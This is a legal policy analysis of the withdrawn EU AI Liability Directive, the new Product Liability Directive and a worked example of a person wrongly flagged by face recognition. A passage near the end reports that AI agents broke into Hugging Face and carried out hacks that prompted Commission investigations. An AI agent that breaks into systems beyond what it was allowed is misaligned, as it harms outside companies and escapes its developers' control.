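Hacker's most unusual proposal was the "sustainable design defect". A model would be defective if the developer could have used another that performed about as well with a smaller carbon footprint. Developers would also have to make this comparison under the AI Act, whatever the model's risk category. The AI Act duty would be easier to enforce than the liability rule, because product liability compensates people for damage that a defect caused them, and no one can trace damage from a flood or heatwave to a particular company's choice of model.

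### What changed in the 2024 assessment

Hacker returned to the subject when the Parliament's legal affairs committee requested a second look at the Commission's impact assessment. *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024), published by the Parliament's research service in September 2024, found that the Commission had left out some policy options and cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, particularly for strict liability.

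Hacker still wanted a regulation, but now one that covered all software. In the 2023 article, he had wanted conventional software to follow the same rules as AI if it was complex and opaque enough. By 2024, he thought separate rules for the two were hard to justify, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, a summary of the assessment by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. If lawmakers kept the focus on AI, he wanted guidelines with examples of what counted as AI.

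Extending the AILD to all software would bring ordinary software under its rule for AI outside the high-risk category, which depended on how hard it was to prove causation. MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* points out that courts applying the AILD would have judged this difficulty by features of AI such as autonomy and opacity, so it is unclear how they would judge it for ordinary software.

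Hacker also changed his approach to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. In the article, he had called for separating liability from that list, but in the assessment he kept it and added a wider category of "high-impact" systems, which included self-driving cars, other AI in transport and most insurance AI. McCann FitzGerald notes that general-purpose AI would also belong to this category. Victims could get evidence from providers of general-purpose AI and, if a provider had broken certain safety duties in the AI Act, benefit from a presumption of causation. The proposal brought Hacker closer to the Future of Life Institute's position because this help no longer depended on a high-risk use, but it was still far short of strict liability.

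Hacker became more cautious about strict liability in general. He kept the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate harm, but the Parliament's summary says only that the study "discusses" a mixed system of fault-based and strict liability. McCann FitzGerald lists strict liability for high-risk AI among the recommendations, then describes what such a regime would need if lawmakers introduced one. MediaLaws reads the study as weighing the benefits against the risks without finding a balance. The risks included more vexatious lawsuits, the loss of useful AI products and less innovation, especially by small firms. Hacker was firmer about banned systems, recommending either strict liability or presumptions of fault and causation that the defendant could not rebut.

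### A simpler rule from Bertolini

The same committee commissioned another study, Andrea Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, which appeared in July 2025, five months after the Commission had listed the AILD for withdrawal. Bertolini (2025) recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the victim. Hacker and Bertolini had long agreed that uniform rules were needed, and Hacker's 2023 article cites earlier work by Bertolini in support of a single regulation.

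Bertolini's plan is simpler, partly because the victim has one defendant and doesn't need to know which company in the supply chain made the mistake. Hacker's joint liability for foundation models also spares victims from having to find out, but the two companies must then divide the compensation between them. Bertolini also uses the AI Act's definition of high risk, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. That avoids a dispute over a second list, but the rule wouldn't help someone injured by a system that isn't on the Act's list.

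Credit scoring and recruitment are on the Act's list, so a strict liability rule for everything on it has to account for lenders that rightly refuse a loan. Lawmakers could decide that a justified refusal is not damage, but they would then need a way to tell justified refusals from unjustified ones. Hacker's presumptions leave that same question to the court.

Bertolini thought withdrawing the AILD would probably leave the EU with fragmented rules, but did not want to keep the directive as written. According to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025), the study concluded that the original directive was even worse than no legislation.

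## Why was the directive withdrawn, and what does the law now offer?

Lawmakers did not negotiate the AILD for most of the time between 2022 and 2025. Its definitions depended on the AI Act, so they suspended work on it until they had finished the Act. In July 2024, the European Commission sent the Parliament and the Council a revised text that matched the Act's final wording. The revision also gave more responsibility to companies that deploy AI, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

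Talks resumed slowly. The Council published comments from national governments in October 2024. The Parliament's legal affairs committee debated the proposal in December and held a hearing on 30 January 2025 that included a presentation of Hacker's 2024 impact assessment. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member of the European Parliament (MEP) in charge of the proposal, planned a draft report for June and expected the votes in early 2026.

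On 11 February 2025, the Commission adopted its work programme for the year, which listed the AI Liability Directive among the proposals to withdraw. The reason it gave, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission added that it would consider making another proposal or choosing a different approach.

Accounts of the withdrawal differ on the date because the process took almost eight months. The Commission announced its plan in February, approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published the official notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), on 6 October. Bertolini's study for the Parliament came out on 24 July, according to Inside Privacy, eight days after the Commission approved the withdrawal.

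The Parliament did little to save the directive. According to its timeline, its internal market committee, which advised on the file, called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May and urged the legal affairs committee to seek its rejection. On 3 December, the legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. A lawsuit would probably have failed. In Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), Cristina Frattone expected the EU's Court of Justice to uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission had failed to justify it adequately.

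### Why did the Commission give up?

Some critics blame the United States. In October 2026, the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak was still urging the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Washington's views were already known, so they may have played some part. But US Vice President JD Vance's speech criticising the EU's digital rules at the AI Action Summit in Paris that February can't explain the decision, because he gave it on the same day that the Commission adopted its work programme. The list of withdrawals, which had about 30 entries when the Commission completed them, must have been ready before then.

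The Commission's wish to simplify EU law better explains the timing. The Commission presented its work programme as a way to reduce administrative burdens, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the Paris summit that "we have to cut red tape". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for technology companies, welcomed the decision. Voss told IAPP that the Commission had caved in to lobbyists who feared any liability rules. Before the announcement, however, he had been less protective of the directive. Stieffatre reports in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Voss defended it in a committee debate as a way to bring together 27 different liability laws, but said he would consider dropping it if it had no added value.

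Governments had also been unenthusiastic from the start. Bird & Bird describe diplomats as indifferent, and Linklaters' *EU AI Liability Directive on hold*, written nearly two years after the proposal, reported doubts in both the Parliament and the Council. The Commission still gives governments' reluctance as its reason for the withdrawal. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Commissioner Jozef Síkela told MEPs in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive but met "big reluctance by the Council".

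That reluctance doesn't explain the timing of the withdrawal. Only seven months had passed since the revised text. The Council had held only preliminary discussions, and Poland, which chaired its meetings in the first half of 2025, wanted to continue. Some other proposals on the withdrawal list had been pending since 2011. Most likely, weak support made the AILD easy to drop, and the simplification drive gave the Commission a reason to drop it that year.

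### Similar complaints, opposite conclusions

Hacker and the directive's opponents noticed some of the same problems, including the overlap between the two proposals. Hacker called for a single set of rules because of this overlap, while opponents concluded that the new PLD made the AILD unnecessary. In July 2024, Voss also worried about the overlap but thought the product rules left enough "loopholes" to justify continuing with the AILD.

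The opponents' argument works best for a developer like SmartView, which a victim could sue under either set of rules. It doesn't work for a company that only uses AI, such as Ms Smith's bank, or for losses that product liability doesn't cover.

Splitting the rules into two proposals also made it possible to abandon one of them. Hacker suspected that the Commission had split them because EU law already governed product liability while national law governed the rest, and he noted that different departments had written the proposals. With a single regulation, opponents of the AILD's rules would have had to strip them out or reject the product liability reform along with them. They might well have rejected both, and the EU could have ended up with neither.

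Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the withdrawal by arguing that the AILD would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Hacker had also warned that minimum harmonisation would cause fragmentation. But without the directive, EU countries don't even share its basic rules on evidence. Virkkunen's argument therefore supports replacing the AILD with a uniform regulation, as Hacker wanted, rather than withdrawing it without a replacement.

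Commentators disagree about how much this fragmentation matters. The lawyer Peter Craddock told IAPP that differences between national laws don't usually change outcomes much, while Ani Nozadze, a compliance specialist, expected a patchwork of rules that would be especially expensive for small firms. Frattone points out that the AILD would have saved businesses less than its supporters hoped, because businesses would still have needed experts on each country's tort law. She concludes that victims lost more from the withdrawal than businesses did.

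Hacker had expected countries' attachment to their own tort law to rule out a regulation. The AILD demanded much less of governments, since it left them to define fault and damage, but they still didn't want it. If they were protecting their own tort law, the Commission gained little from its caution. But governments that saw a threat to their legal traditions would probably have fought the directive, whereas Bird & Bird describe them as indifferent. Indifference fits better with a belief that the new PLD already did most of what the AILD was meant to do.

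### The product liability law that survived

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new PLD into national law. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether that law covers software. If Ms Smith's bank installed SmartView's software in 2025, she may be unable to use the new rules, although a substantial update to the software could count as a new product.

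The adopted text keeps most of the PLD Proposal's rules on evidence, including the presumptions of a defect. The rule for technically complex cases is slightly easier to use than in the draft. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Under the recitals, claimants need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is difficult. In return, defendants can now ask a court to order the claimant to disclose evidence too.

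A few of the changes resemble Hacker's recommendations:

| Hacker's recommendation | The new PLD |
|---|---|
| Put the exemption for non-commercial open-source software in the binding text | Yes |
| Hold companies liable for open-source code in their commercial products | Yes, according to the recitals |
| Make companies disclose evidence in a form that lawyers can understand | Partly; a court can require this if the cost and effort are proportionate |
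| Set up an EU fund for victims of undiscoverable defects | Partly; countries may use national schemes when nobody is liable or able to pay |
| Allow disclosure before a lawsuit starts | No; this depends on national law |
| Cover pure economic loss, at least for high-risk AI | No |
| Cover property used only for business | No |

These similarities don't show that lawmakers followed Hacker. The law professor Gerhard Wagner, for example, had also called for a binding open-source exemption.

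The rejected recommendations matter more for many victims of AI. According to Verfassungsblog, the new PLD also leaves out violations of personality rights, such as privacy and reputation. Manufacturers still have a defence for undiscoverable defects. Anyone with a claim outside these limits has to rely on other laws, mainly national tort law.

### What could Ms Smith claim now?

If SmartView sold its software to the bank in 2027 and the same mistake happened, Ms Smith would have a good chance of proving a defect. Hacker thought that naming the wrong person was an obvious malfunction, like the exploding glass bottle in the Commission's example. If so, she would not need an expert to examine the training data. The same argument would rarely help someone challenging a credit score or a prediction of job performance, because those mistakes are much harder to identify.

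SmartView might reply that all face recognition makes some mistakes, so one wrong match isn't a malfunction. If a court agreed, she could try to show that the skewed data broke the AI Act's rules. But Stanciuc reports that the AI omnibus, a package of amendments, has delayed a core part of the Act, and she couldn't rely on a duty that did not yet apply. She could also argue that the technology made proof too difficult, and use the skewed data to help show that a defect was likely.

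The court can also presume causation when the damage is typical of the defect. Hacker thought this covered Ms Smith's eviction and late fees, because an average person could expect such consequences when software wrongly identifies someone as a bank robber. He concluded that she had several "highly promising routes" to damages from SmartView.

But these are pure economic losses, which the new PLD doesn't cover. Hacker criticises this exclusion later in the same article, but doesn't apply it to his own example. Suppose the eviction costs her €8,000, the late fees come to €3,000, and she pays €2,000 to treat a medically recognised depression that followed. Even if she proves the defect, she can recover at most €2,000 of the €13,000 under the new PLD, plus any compensation for suffering that national law allows. SmartView could also dispute whether depression is a typical result of a wrong match.

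She has to seek the other €11,000 elsewhere. The new PLD gives her no claim against the bank, but she is its customer, and contract law generally compensates financial loss. The bank broke its contract if it froze her accounts without a valid reason. In Germany, it would then have to prove that it was not at fault. The bank's best defence would probably be a clause allowing it to freeze accounts when it suspects a crime.

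Data protection law gives Ms Smith another claim against the bank. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and it entitles them to compensation for financial and non-financial harm if a company breaks its rules. She must prove that the bank broke the rules and that this harmed her, but the bank must then show that it bears no responsibility. The restriction might apply even if an employee approved the match. In the 2023 *Schufa* case, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025, it held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people affected by automated decisions are entitled to an explanation of how the company used their data. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator weighs the competing interests. Ms Smith could ask for this explanation without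 first showing that a claim for damages was plausible, which the AILD would have required.

Her claim against SmartView is harder because she has no contract with it. Baker McKenzie (2026) note that fault-based claims over AI now generally depend on national tort law, which differs widely on financial loss. French law generally treats financial loss like any other damage. German law usually compensates it only if the defendant intended the harm or broke a law meant to protect people like the victim. A court would have to decide whether the AI Act's data rules are such a law. These differences could decide whether SmartView pays anything towards the €11,000, even if Craddock is right that national differences seldom matter much.

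National courts also differ on access to evidence. Verfassungsblog contrasts a 2014 German ruling that let a credit agency keep its scoring formula secret with a 2020 Dutch ruling against an automated system for detecting welfare fraud. So Ms Smith may have a reasonable case against the bank that relied on the software, but only an uncertain one against the company that made it. Someone wrongly identified as a thief by a shop's cameras would be worse off, since they might have no contract with anyone involved.

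### The calls of 2026 to bring liability rules back

Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist MEP who had helped negotiate the AI Act, began asking for a new version of the directive soon after the Commission announced the withdrawal. They wrote to von der Leyen and two commissioners to propose including an updated directive in the next package to simplify digital law, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*.

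Their cause gained support in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several MEPs saw the incidents as evidence of gaps in the law and worried that people and European businesses lacked protection when AI companies ran dangerous experiments.

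The new PLD would do almost nothing for a company in Hugging Face's position. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it doesn't apply to a model that its developer is still testing and has not put on the market or into service. The AILD as proposed in 2022 wouldn't have helped much either, since its disclosure orders covered only high-risk systems, and an experimental agent would not necessarily be one. Van Sparrentak therefore wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

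The Parliament debated the issue on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Van Sparrentak asked why AI companies should escape liability when the maker of an exploding phone charger would be held liable. The new PLD treats an AI system that injures someone in much the same way as an exploding charger, which weakens her comparison. Her argument is stronger for financial losses, harm to businesses and accidents during testing.

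Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, said that Socialists and Greens were living on a "different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind American and Chinese competitors. She argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Virkkunen had repeatedly expressed the same view at a summit in Dublin the week before. The Act did become stronger in August, when the Commission gained the power to fine the companies behind general-purpose models. But as Benifei told Tech Policy Press, fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. Kokalari's argument is stronger on the burden of regulation than on what to do for people who have already been harmed.

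Síkela defended the withdrawal in the same debate, saying that the AI Act and the new PLD already covered some aspects of liability. This was a more modest claim than Kokalari's, and Ms Smith's case shows how much partial coverage can leave out.

Even the centre-right is divided. Voss belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, but according to Soares, he used the debate to propose international AI inspections modelled on those for nuclear energy, with mandatory testing and liability requirements. He has also criticised the Commission for enforcing the AI Act too weakly.

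In November, Renew Europe, the liberal group in the Parliament, addressed a different kind of harm in a seminar titled *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026). Product liability law may be more useful in such cases than it is for Ms Smith, because it covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Later that month, the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), but it had not proposed a new liability law.
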